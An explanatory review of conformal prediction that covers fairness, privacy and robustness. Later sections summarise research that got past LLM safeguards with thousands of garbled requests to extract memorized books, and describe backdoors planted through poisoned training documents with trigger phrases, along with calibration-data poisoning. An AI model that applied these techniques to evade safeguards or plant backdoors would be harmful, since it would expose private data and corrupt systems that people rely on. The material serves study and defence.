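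Some methods look for the groups that need correction. *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) describes one based on the observation that algorithmic bias affects only a minority of subgroups, so only those need correction. Bellotti's iterative feedback-adjusted conformity measure (IFACM) repeatedly checks coverage in different regions of the data and adjusts the scores, so that prediction sets grow where coverage is too low and shrink where it is too high. It can find these regions without being given a list of groups.

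### Income and skin lesions

Bellotti and Zhao compared ordinary conformal prediction with Mondrian and IFACM on two datasets, at targets of 80% and 90%. In the first experiment, a neural network predicted people's income class from their age, education, occupation, gender and race. In the second, an image model diagnosed skin lesions from photographs. They followed one majority and two minority subgroups in each:

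| Dataset | Majority subgroup | Minority subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Income | White women over 55 with incomes below $70,000 | Black women and Asian men, both aged 31 to 55, with incomes of at least $140,000 |
| Skin lesions | Women up to 40 with ordinary moles | Women aged 41 to 55 and men over 70, both with benign keratosis, a harmless growth |

The ordinary method, Mondrian and IFACM all came close to the target coverage overall, but the ordinary method covered the majority subgroups too often and the minority subgroups far too rarely. Mondrian and IFACM brought coverage very close to the target in the income subgroups, and closer than the ordinary method did in the skin-lesion subgroups. Both produced larger prediction sets than the ordinary method.

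The experiments show that separate calibration works, but they give little evidence about whether race, sex or age causes the gap. Bellotti and Zhao defined the subgroups partly by the outcome the model is supposed to predict (income or diagnosis), and the majority and minority subgroups differ in that outcome as well as in their demographics. Coverage may have been low for high-earning Black women simply because high incomes are rare and hard to predict. A user also cannot look up a new person's subgroup, because it depends on the unknown outcome.

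Another fairness choice is whether to compare coverage across whole groups or only among people with the same true outcome. Suppose a triage model covers 80% of patients who need immediate care and 95% of the rest, whatever their age. If 20% of younger patients and 60% of older patients need immediate care, coverage is 92% for the young and 86% for the old, even though patients with the same need get equal coverage. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) finds that the two kinds of equality are generally incompatible. *FedCF* (2025) builds on a framework that looks for the smallest prediction sets that keep the coverage gap within a chosen limit. The user has to choose and justify both that limit and the definition of fairness.

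### The case for equal coverage

Romano and colleagues argue that every group should get the same coverage. Using the medical survey, which has 15,656 usable records, they first gave everyone an interval of the same length, 2.91 on a logarithmic scale. At a target of 90%, these intervals covered 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. Calibrating each group separately brought coverage to about 90% for both, with an average interval length of 2.74 for non-white people and 3.15 for white people.

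Romano and colleagues defend unequal interval lengths against the objection that they are a new form of unfairness. They argue that a long interval is an honest signal to the decision maker that predictions for that group are very uncertain, and that hiding this would be worse. The difference in length should prompt someone to collect more data or find more informative inputs. They suggest that equal coverage with equal length might indicate truly fair treatment.

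Their results also show that separate calibration isn't always necessary. When the network estimated how widely outcomes vary from person to person, a single calibration for everyone gave coverage of 90.5% for non-white people and 89.4% for white people.

### What happens when people use the sets

The argument for equal coverage concerns the information decision makers receive. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested how people use that information. They recruited 600 people online, 200 for each of three tasks: naming the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, naming an occupation from a short biography, and recognising the emotion in a voice recording. For each task, they randomly assigned 50 participants to each of four conditions. Participants in one condition had no help, while those in the other three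 saw ordinary conformal sets, Mondrian sets, or "average-k" sets, which a developer tunes to a chosen average size. All the sets aimed at 90% coverage. After 20 practice questions, each participant answered 50 that counted, for a total of 30,000 answers.

The researchers measured how much the sets helped participants with each group of people shown or described by dividing the odds of a correct answer with sets by the odds without. For photographs of younger people, Mondrian sets multiplied the odds by 1.37. For photographs of older people, the sets multiplied the odds by 0.91, a slight drop that was not statistically significant. Dividing 1.37 by 0.91 gives a benefit ratio of 1.51 between the most and least helped groups. A ratio of 1 would mean that the sets helped all groups equally.

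| Task and groups | Sets | Coverage gap | Gap in average set size | Benefit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, by age | Ordinary | 11.4 points | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Mondrian | 2.6 points | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, by gender | Ordinary | 2.7 points | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Mondrian | 0.0 points | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices, by gender | Ordinary | 3.9 points | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | Mondrian | 0.6 points | 0.71 | 1.28 |

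In all three tasks, Mondrian sets made coverage more equal and the benefit less equal, as Cresswell and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration. To raise coverage for a group that is harder to predict, Mondrian calibration has to add answers to that group's sets, while it can remove answers from the easier group's sets. People do best with small sets, especially sets with a single answer, so the group that the model already predicted well gains most.

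They recommend equalizing set size instead of coverage, but set size can't be the whole explanation for the unequal benefit. In the biography task, the average size of average-k sets differed by only 0.01 between men and women, yet the benefit ratio was 1.34, the highest of the three methods. The benefit ratio compares the most and least helped groups, so it can never fall below 1, and chance alone pushes it up, particularly in the photograph task with its four age groups. The consistent increase across three tasks is better evidence than any single ratio. The participants were paid volunteers, not doctors or recruiters, and experts may use prediction sets differently.

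### Later evidence

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, also objects to equal coverage on practical grounds, because it makes prediction sets larger on average and because splitting the calibration data by group makes coverage more likely to fall below the target.

*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes two members of the earlier one, extended the experiments to five conformal methods and added a fourth task, predicting income, with language models in place of human participants. On the original three tasks, Mondrian sets were less fair than ordinary ones with both people and language models, but by different amounts. For biographies, the benefit ratio rose from 1.12 to 1.33 with people, but only from 1.07 to 1.08 with the language model. For voices, it rose from 1.01 to 1.28 with people and from 1.11 to 1.79 with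 the model.

In all four tasks, benefits tended to be less equal under methods with a smaller coverage gap and more equal under methods with a smaller gap in set size. Each trend rests on only five methods, and Liu and colleagues present the trends as correlations. The researchers favour label-clustered conformal prediction, which sorts the possible answers into clusters of similar difficulty and computes one threshold per cluster from everyone's data, ignoring demographic groups. In their tests, it usually gave a good balance between helping overall and helping groups equally.

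These results support making set sizes equal between groups, whereas Romano and colleagues argue for equal coverage. The goals differ, so the results do not refute their argument. How much each goal matters depends on how people use the sets. If triage software lets nurses choose only from the set, they are certain to make a mistake when it omits the correct level, so coverage deserves more weight. If nurses can overrule the software, they can still choose a level that the set omits, but a large set gives them little help, so set size matters more.

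Equal set sizes would not be enough in either case. Sets could average 1.5 levels for both walk-in and ambulance patients and still cover 98% of walk-in patients but only 58% of ambulance patients. A hospital can measure how its sets affect nurses' decisions by comparing decisions made with and without them, separately for each group of patients. Cresswell and colleagues paid participants a total of £1,500 for their three experiments, though trained nurses' time would cost more.

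## Privacy of the people in the data

A hospital that calibrates by group needs each patient's sex, age or ethnicity as well as a recorded outcome, so better coverage can require more sensitive data. Coverage does not measure how much of that data an outsider could recover from the finished system.

Suppose the triage hospital uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the past patients most similar to a new one and predicts the new patient's urgency level from theirs. The classifier has to keep its training records, so its file contains every training patient's age, vital signs, complaint and urgency level in readable form. If the hospital calibrates it on 999 other patients, its prediction sets will contain the recorded level 90% of the time, but anyone who gets a copy of the file can still read the training records.

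By contrast, the earlier procedure that lists all three levels nine times out of ten, whoever the patient is, reveals nothing about anyone because it uses no patient data. Its coverage is also 90%.

### Membership inference and reconstruction

Most models do not store records this openly, but they still retain traces of them, which researchers usually demonstrate with attacks. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already knows a person's record and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. Learning this can itself be harmful. For example, if a clinic trained a model only on patients with HIV, membership reveals the diagnosis. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover the contents of a training record.

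Membership inference works because models tend to be more confident about cases they trained on. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a patient, Anna, was in the triage hospital's training data. The attacker collects similar data and trains many imitations of the hospital's classifier, half with Anna's record and half without. The imitations trained on her record give her recorded level a probability of about 0.95, and the others give it about 0.65. If the real classifier gives it 0.93, her record was probably in the training data. This is called a likelihood-ratio attack because it compares how likely the real classifier's output would be if her record was in the training data with how likely it would be if it wasn't.

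An attack can prove that a system leaks, but as Cresswell points out, a failed attack does not show that the system is safe, because a stronger one might succeed. Researchers therefore look for a guarantee that holds against every attack.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the main guarantee of this kind. It compares two runs of a procedure $M$, such as training a classifier, on datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person's record. The procedure must include some deliberate randomness, and it is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

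$$P\big(M(D) \in S\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(M(D') \in S\big) + \delta$$

for all such pairs of datasets, in either order, and for every set $S$ of possible outputs. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy.

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, including Anna's record can make any output at most $e$, or about 2.7, times as likely. If an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that her record is in the data, then by Bayes' rule no output can raise that probability above 73% or lower it below 27%, whatever method the attacker uses. The table gives the upper limit for several values of $\varepsilon$.

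| $\varepsilon$ | Largest ratio of probabilities | Highest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

The term $\delta$ allows for rare outputs that break the limit. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction* that $\delta$ be at most about one divided by the number of records. Even a value that small can be too large, because a hospital that publishes the complete record of one of its 999 patients, chosen at random, satisfies the inequality with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/999$.

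Developers usually get this guarantee by adding noise. To train a neural network privately, they work out how each training example would change the weights, shrink any change that exceeds a fixed size, and add random noise to the total. Nothing anyone later does with the finished network can weaken the guarantee. But if the hospital uses the same records again, the privacy losses add up, so two releases with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 2$ together have $\varepsilon = 3$.

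Differential privacy is in some ways stricter than coverage. It needs no assumption about where the data came from, and it protects every person in the data, including the most unusual, whereas coverage is an average over patients. However, differential privacy does not require the output to be useful, so a classifier that picks urgency levels at random is perfectly private.

### What uncertainty outputs reveal

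The likelihood-ratio attack relies on the classifier's reported probabilities, so a hospital that publishes more about its model's uncertainty may expose more about its patients. *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares the attacker's advantage over random guessing for three kinds of output: the probabilities of all possible answers, the probability of the correct answer alone, and a prediction set containing every answer whose probability reaches a known threshold.

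In one simulation, there were ten possible answers and the correct one had a true probability of 50%. Models gave the correct answer an average probability of 60% if they had trained on the case and 50% if they had not. An attacker trying to tell whether a model had trained on the case learned most from the full probabilities, less from the correct answer's probability, and least from the prediction set.

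Part of this ranking follows from logic. Anyone with all the probabilities and the threshold can work out the set, so the set cannot reveal more than the probabilities do. The order of the other two outputs is based on the simulations, because a set also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues also derived a mathematical limit on the attacker's advantage, but it is no lower for ordinary prediction sets than for full probabilities.

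They did not test a system that gives only its single best answer. A prediction set can reveal more than a single answer because its size can depend on whether the classifier trained on a person's record. With the triage threshold, a set contains every level with a probability of at least 0.25. If the classifier trained on Anna's record and gives "urgent" 0.95, her set is {urgent}. If it did not, and gives "urgent" 0.65 and "immediate" 0.30, her set is {urgent, immediate}. The best answer is "urgent" in both cases. So a hospital that replaces probabilities with prediction sets reveals less, but one that replaces single answers with prediction sets may well reveal more. Single answers are not completely safe either, since answers about training cases tend to be more stable, and attackers can alter an input slightly to see whether the answer changes.

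Overconfidence about training cases helped the attacker in every setting Zhu and colleagues tried, so better calibration also protects privacy to some extent. Noisier data and smaller training sets reduced the attacker's advantage when overconfidence stayed the same. But a smaller training set often makes a model more overconfident, which would help the attacker.

Including or excluding answers partly at random also reduced the advantage, but too much randomness makes the sets useless. The simulations drew probabilities from a mathematical model that Zhu and colleagues checked against two image classifiers, each trained on 4,000 images. The simulations are better evidence for the ranking than for how much information a real medical system would leak.

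### An attacker's own prediction intervals

In one of Cherubin's conformal attacks, the attacker tried to reconstruct one person's record from a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. The attacker knew the model's weights and every other training record, which is far more than most real attackers would know. For each attribute of the missing record, the attack produced a conformal interval with a 90% coverage target. Cherubin ran it against ordinary models and models trained with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 5$.

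| Attribute | Average width, ordinary model | Average width, private model |
|---|---|---|
| Age, in years | 15.3 | 44.6 |
| Education, on a numbered scale | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| Capital gain, in dollars | 829 | 4,899 |
| Capital loss, in dollars | 24 | 258 |
| Hours worked per week | 10.9 | 43.4 |
| Income class, 0 or 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Coverage was between 90% and 100% for every attribute, whether or not the model was private. The intervals were informative only for the ordinary model. Against the private model, the average age interval was 45 years wide, enough to include most working adults, and the attacker's best guesses were no better than the median of the known records. A hospital that runs such an attack on its own model should look at the width of the intervals, since coverage would be about 90% whether or not the model is private.

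This attack did not come close to the worst case that the private model's guarantee allows. At $\varepsilon = 5$, an output can be up to 148 times as likely with a person's record as without it, which would let a perfect attack determine with near certainty whether the record was in the data.

### The calibration set needs its own protection

Training a model privately protects only the patients in the training data. The threshold for the prediction sets is computed from the scores of different patients, those in the calibration data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues point out in *Private Prediction Sets* (2021) that the prediction sets are therefore not private even if the model is.

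Suppose an attacker knows the scores of all the triage hospital's 999 calibration patients except Ben. Among the known scores, the 899th smallest is 0.74 and the 900th is 0.77. The hospital's threshold will be 0.74 if Ben's score is below 0.74, 0.77 if his score is above 0.77, and exactly his score if it is in between.

The attacker also knows Ben's readings and sees that the classifier gives him 0.80 for immediate, 0.15 for urgent and 0.05 for routine. His score is one minus the probability of his recorded level, so it must be 0.20, 0.85 or 0.95. A threshold of 0.74 means staff recorded him as immediate, and a threshold of 0.77 means they recorded him as urgent or routine. Even if the hospital keeps the threshold secret, an attacker who can see the probabilities and prediction sets can estimate it by checking which levels the sets leave out.

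To prevent this, Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the threshold partly at random. They divide the range of scores into $m$ bins and pick one of the bin edges, with a probability that falls off exponentially the further the edge is from the intended rank. Because the random choice might be too low, they aim for a higher rank than usual. As a share of the $n$ calibration scores, the new rank is

$$\frac{(n+1)(1-\alpha)}{n(1-\gamma\alpha)} + \frac{2}{\varepsilon n}\ln\frac{m}{\gamma\alpha},$$

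where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses to make the result as small as possible. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and 100 bins, the triage hospital would aim for roughly the 924th smallest score instead of the 900th. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a rank above 999, so the threshold would be about as high as the largest score and the sets would contain nearly every level.

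This privacy preserves the full coverage guarantee but makes patients' prediction sets larger. *Private Prediction Sets* reports a tiny increase in an image classification test with 5,000 calibration images and $\varepsilon = 8$. Private training enlarged the sets much more because it lowered the model's accuracy from 73% to 67%.

With less data or stricter privacy, the cost of private calibration is easy to see. *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search* (2025) tested the same method on simulated data with two possible answers, 2,400 calibration cases and a coverage target of 90%:

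| $\varepsilon$ for calibration | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 94.0% | 1.57 |
| 1 | 92.2% | 1.48 |
| 5 | 90.5% | 1.42 |
| 10 | 90.2% | 1.41 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, practically every set contained both answers, so the sets were useless.

The same paper proposes a faster method that finds the threshold by repeated halving, using noisy counts of the scores below each midpoint. Its sets averaged about 1.40 answers at every privacy level, with 90% coverage, although the theory guarantees this coverage only approximately. The comparison seems too favourable to the new method. That method satisfies a related definition of privacy with parameter $\rho$, and the experiments appear to treat $\rho = 1$ as equivalent to $\varepsilon = 1$. By the paper's conversion rule, when $\delta$ is 0.00001, $\rho = 1$ corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 7.8, and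 $\rho = 0.1$ to about 2.2. At those values of $\varepsilon$, the 2021 method's sets average between 1.41 and 1.46 answers, so most of the difference disappears.

Wu and colleagues save data in another way, by using every record for both training and calibration. Private training reduces the problem of low scores for training patients because it makes the classifier nearly the same with or without any one patient. To compensate for the remaining effect, they lower the permitted error rate from $\alpha$ to $e^{-\varepsilon}(\alpha-\delta)$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the privacy parameters of the training. For a target of 10%, the permitted rate is about 9.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ but only 3.7% at $\varepsilon = 1$, so the method suits strict privacy best.

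In tests with a total $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the new method often gave shorter intervals than the 2021 method. With small datasets, the 2021 method nearly always picked the largest score. But the new method's coverage proof requires two assumptions beyond exchangeability. The random choice must not favour low thresholds on average, and every threshold the method might choose must have roughly the right error rate.

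All these methods require patients to trust whoever collects the calibration data. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (Penso, Goldberger and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement. Each person randomises their label before sending it. With three urgency levels and $\varepsilon = 1$, they send the true level with probability 58% and each of the others with probability 21%. The collector cannot be sure of anyone's level but knows exactly how much noise there is, so the earlier correction for uniform label noise applies.

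This much noise requires a lot of data. By the earlier formula, with the same 5% risk of falling short, the safety margin for 999 patients is 21 percentage points, which makes a 90% target unreachable. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 18,000 patients. This version also protects only the labels, because people send their other details unchanged. In a second version, people compute their own scores and send only a randomised yes or no answer to whether their score is below a proposed threshold. That protects the other details too, but everyone needs access to the model.

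### Text that language models memorize

Large language models train on huge amounts of text from the internet and other sources, which can include personal information, and they can sometimes reproduce long passages of that text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly as in the original, and then kept asking for more. This worked directly on two models. For the other two, the researchers first had to get past the safeguards by sending many garbled versions of the request until one worked. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* each model reproduced almost word for word.

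| Model | Garbled requests needed | Share of the book reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

These are the most successful runs for one very famous book, and the settings differed between models, so they can't be used to rank the models by overall risk. Across the eleven copyrighted books that Ahmed and colleagues tried, most experiments recovered 10% or less. Developers have since released several newer generations, which may behave differently. A private person's details probably appear far less often in the training data than a bestseller, which should make them harder to extract. The experiment does show that safeguards added after training may not prevent a model from reproducing memorized text.

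Tests that look only for exact copies of training data underestimate the privacy risk, because a medical note with two words changed can still disclose the diagnosis. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) measured the probability that a model continues a passage either exactly or with up to five small edits. For one passage, the probability was zero for an exact copy but 86% for a near copy. Larger models generally carried a higher risk.

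Differentially private training limits what a model memorizes as it learns. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with one billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from the start on the same data as Google's earlier Gemma 2. It was the largest openly available model trained this way at its release. Its privacy guarantee has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of about one in ten billion. Each update to the weights combined about 518,000 text sequences, because private training needs very large batches to perform well despite the noise it adds.

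To test for memorization, the team gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of about a million training passages and compared its next 50 tokens with the original. They found no exact or approximate copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some. However, private training greatly reduced the model's ability. VaultGemma answered 52% of the questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a science test, and 11% on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 71% and 40% for a similar-sized Gemma 3 model without private training. The team describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. Cresswell notes that private training can also reduce accuracy most for under-represented groups.

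VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than all of a person's data. The training procedure could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. For seven copies together, the limit on $\varepsilon$ rises from 2 to 14, and an output could then be more than a million times as likely with the document as without it. Someone whose name and address appear on hundreds of web pages has even less formal protection.

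Many developers apply differential privacy only when they adapt an existing model to new data. If a hospital adapts a public language model to its clinical notes this way, the privacy guarantee covers the notes but not the text the original model learned from. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security.

### Consent and lawful use

Measurements of leakage can matter in court. Ahmed and colleagues report that US courts had decided two copyright lawsuits over language model training by January 2026. In both cases, the court found that such training can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. A German court found that both the text memorized inside a model and the text it outputs can be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal.

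No value of $\varepsilon$ determines whether someone was entitled to use the data. Suppose a hospital trains and calibrates its classifier on records that patients gave only for their treatment. It uses differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ throughout and has enough data to keep its prediction sets small at 90% coverage. An attacker learns almost nothing about any one patient, but the patients never agreed to this use. If patients at another hospital agreed to publish their full records, that hospital could use them without differential privacy and break no promise.

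If a patient later withdraws consent, a small $\varepsilon$ means that the classifier would probably have been much the same without that patient's record. The record stays on the hospital's server until someone deletes it, and a thief who copies the server gets the original data without noise. Local randomisation reduces this risk because the collector never receives the true values. For records that are not randomised in this way, the surest protection is to collect only the details the hospital needs.

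Differential privacy also permits conclusions about people who were never in the data. An insurer could learn from a differentially private study that people with a certain job and postcode tend to fall ill, and then charge all of them more. Removing any one person's record would hardly change that finding, so the privacy guarantee still holds for every participant. Legislators and the people affected should decide whether the insurer may commission such a study or use its findings.

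## Attacks on inputs, training data and calibration data

Attackers can change an AI system's predictions by altering its inputs, training data or calibration data. Researchers have extended conformal prediction to resist all three attacks, but each extension works only if the attacker's changes stay within a stated limit.

### Why an attacker is worse than bad luck

Coverage is an average over cases that arrive by chance, so it can be much lower on cases that an attacker picks. Suppose a spam filter gives the prediction set {ordinary} to 5% of past spam. A spammer with a copy of the filter can test a thousand messages, find about 50 that get through, and send one of them to a million people. The filter then misses every copy of that message, even though it still misses only 5% of the old spam.

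Attacks can also be too rare to noticeably change overall coverage. If 1% of the triage hospital's patients invent symptoms to be seen sooner, and their prediction sets are all wrong, coverage falls only from 90% to 89.1%.

The earlier bound for distribution shift is little help here. An attacker who makes an invisible change to every image can raise the total variation distance to 1, because the altered images may never occur among unaltered ones. The bound then allows coverage to fall to zero. Researchers therefore assume a limit on how much the attacker can change each input.

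### Altered inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how each number in the input affects the model's error, change each number slightly in the direction that increases the error, and repeat.

The attacker is usually limited to changing the input by a distance of at most $r$, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input's numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.25 lets the attacker change every number by about 0.0045, roughly one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

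The attack raises the score of the correct answer without changing the threshold. Suppose a hospital classifies skin photographs with a threshold of 0.75, and an attacker can raise any score by up to 0.20. The attacker can exclude from the prediction set every correct diagnosis whose original score was above 0.55. If 70% of correct diagnoses originally scored 0.55 or less, coverage can fall from 90% to 70%.

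The remedy is to raise the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 by adding 0.2, the most the attacker can increase a score. A correct diagnosis that scored 0.75 or less before the attack scores at most 0.95 after it, so it stays in the set and coverage is at least 90% again. But the sets now include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.05, instead of at least 0.25.

Proving how far an attacker can move the score is difficult because a neural network's output may change sharply when its input changes slightly. One solution is to build a network whose output can never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* tested this on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with a coverage target of 90% and a very small attack distance of 0.02. The prediction sets averaged 111 classes and contained the correct class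 for 97.4% of the images.

### Adding noise to limit the attacker

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the classifier's scores over them. The noisy copies of an altered image look much like the noisy copies of the original, so the two averages cannot differ by much.

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) gets smaller sets from this idea by using the whole distribution of the noisy scores as well as their average. Its tests used 10,000 noisy copies per image. In the ImageNet comparison against the Lipschitz network, the method had only 1,024 copies per image and put all 1,000 classes in every set. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) introduced a method that needs only about 200 copies.

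*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) shows that a single noisy copy of each image can be enough for robustness. The method adds noise once to every calibration image and every new image. Because all the images are treated the same way, they remain exchangeable, and coverage is still 90% for images that no attacker has altered.

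Now consider one image, and let $\beta$ be the chance, over the random noise, that its set contains the correct answer. Moving the image by a distance $r$ can lower this chance to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\beta) - r/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the noisy images that succeed from those that fail, and the attacker moves the image straight towards it. Some images have a higher $\beta$ than others, but the function is convex, so its average over all images is at least its value at the average $\beta$. This gives

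$$\text{coverage under attack} \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - r/\sigma\big).$$

To guarantee 90% under attack, the developer calibrates for a higher level, found by changing the minus sign in the same formula to a plus. The table shows the results of both versions for a calibration set of 999 images.

| Attack distance divided by noise, $r/\sigma$ | Guaranteed coverage if calibrated for 90% | Level needed to guarantee 90% | Rank of the threshold |
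|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 900th |
| 0.25 | 84.9% | 93.7% | 938th |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 96.3% | 963rd |
| 1 | 61.1% | 98.9% | 989th |
| 2 | 23.6% | 99.95% | None |

In the last row, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, so every set would contain every answer. More noise reduces the ratio, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

With a large image model, the single-copy method processed 5,000 ImageNet images in under three minutes. A comparable method with 128 copies per image took almost six hours and produced sets of similar size. But with the single-copy method, the same image can get noticeably different sets on different runs. The noise also has to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knows it in advance can break the guarantee.

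### What the limit on inputs leaves out

These guarantees allow the attacker to alter an image but not to choose which one, because the original must still be exchangeable with the calibration images. They don't cover an attacker who, like the spammer, finds one image that fails and submits it a thousand times, even if every alteration is tiny.

The same condition applies to a recent attempt to reduce the computation needed for robustness checks. The standard check by randomised smoothing shows whether any alteration within the limit could change a model's predicted class, but it takes about 2,000 runs of the model per image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces it with a check that needs fewer runs. The new check is calibrated by conformal risk control so that, on average, at most 5% of images pass it after an attacker has changed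 their predicted class. In a test on ImageNet with a distance of 0.14, 70% of images passed the full check and 56% passed the new one, which took 51 runs per image. The full check gives a guarantee for each image, but the new one guarantees only an average, so it suits a system whose users are mostly honest better than one where an attacker can keep trying.

A hospital that wants to keep its prediction sets small can use ordinary ones and measure how much an attack could reduce their coverage. For each labelled case, it works out the highest score an attacker could cause, then counts how often that score stays within the threshold. These cases must have played no part in setting the threshold. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* points out that two earlier papers, including the 2024 one by Zargarbashi and colleagues, did not meet this requirement, so their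 lower limits on the coverage of ordinary sets under attack are not valid.

Another common defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered inputs with correct labels to the training data. It often helps, but by itself it gives no guarantee against new attacks. Cresswell lists side effects including lower accuracy on unaltered inputs and wider gaps in accuracy between classes. In one study of six defences against altered inputs, all six made membership inference easier.

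### Poisoned training data

If an attacker poisons only the training data and knows nothing about the calibration set, the coverage guarantee still holds, because it applies to any classifier. The damaged classifier just produces larger prediction sets.

Attackers can do a lot of harm without reducing coverage. A backdoor makes a model give wrong outputs only when the input contains a trigger. Suppose an attacker adds training records of seriously ill patients whose complaint includes an odd phrase, and labels them all "routine". The classifier learns to associate the phrase with that label. No calibration patient uses the phrase, so measured coverage stays at 90%, but anyone who uses it later gets the prediction set {routine}, however ill they are.

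Poisoning can also target the prediction sets. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents attacks that manipulate the sets while the predicted labels stay correct. Suppose poisoning lowers a patient's probability for "urgent" from 0.94 to 0.60 and raises "immediate" to 0.30. The set grows from one level to two, but the top answer is still "urgent", so an accuracy test would not reveal the attack. The paper gives the example of a doctor who uses the sets to decide which predictions need a closer look.

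An attacker who knows the calibration patients can reduce coverage too. *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) notes that such an attacker could poison the training data so that the classifier does better on those patients than on new ones. The threshold would then be too low, just as if the hospital had trained on its calibration set by mistake.

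Large language models are an obvious target because much of their training text comes from web pages that anyone can write. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a few hundred poisoned documents could install a simple backdoor, which made a model produce nonsense after a trigger phrase. The number needed was about the same for the small and large models tested, although the large ones had trained on much more text. All of them were smaller than the leading commercial models, and subtler backdoors may be harder to install.

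The result means that, for defenders describing an attacker, a limit on the number of documents the attacker controls is more informative than a limit on the percentage. Even an attacker who controls less than 0.01% of the data could control 300 documents in a collection of ten million (0.003%) or a billion (0.00003%).

Conformal methods can also help detect poisoning. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) bases a statistical test for datasets on conformal p-values, which reveal departures from exchangeability. If clean and poisoned records are mixed in random order, they can still be exchangeable with one another, so the hospital would need a trusted batch of records for comparison.

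### Poisoned calibration data

Tampering with a small number of calibration records directly breaks the coverage guarantee. The triage hospital has 999 calibration scores, and its threshold is the 900th smallest. Suppose an attacker picks 50 of the 99 patients whose scores are above the threshold and changes their recorded triage levels to ones to which the classifier assigns a probability close to 1. Those 50 scores move to the low end of the list, so the new 900th smallest score is the old 850th, and coverage for new patients falls to 85%.

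If the hospital checks the threshold on the same records, it finds 900 of the 999 scores within the threshold and reports 90% coverage. It would detect the shortfall by measuring coverage on a fresh sample of 1,000 patients with correct labels, because chance would shift that measurement by only about two percentage points either way.

The attacker's choice of records causes nearly all the damage. If a software fault gave 50 random patients very low scores, only about five of them would have been above the threshold to begin with. Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, analyse this kind of random contamination. If a share $\delta$ of the scores is contaminated, coverage in a large calibration set can fall to

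$$\frac{1-\alpha-\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which is 89.5% for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The random fault costs half a percentage point, and the attacker costs five.

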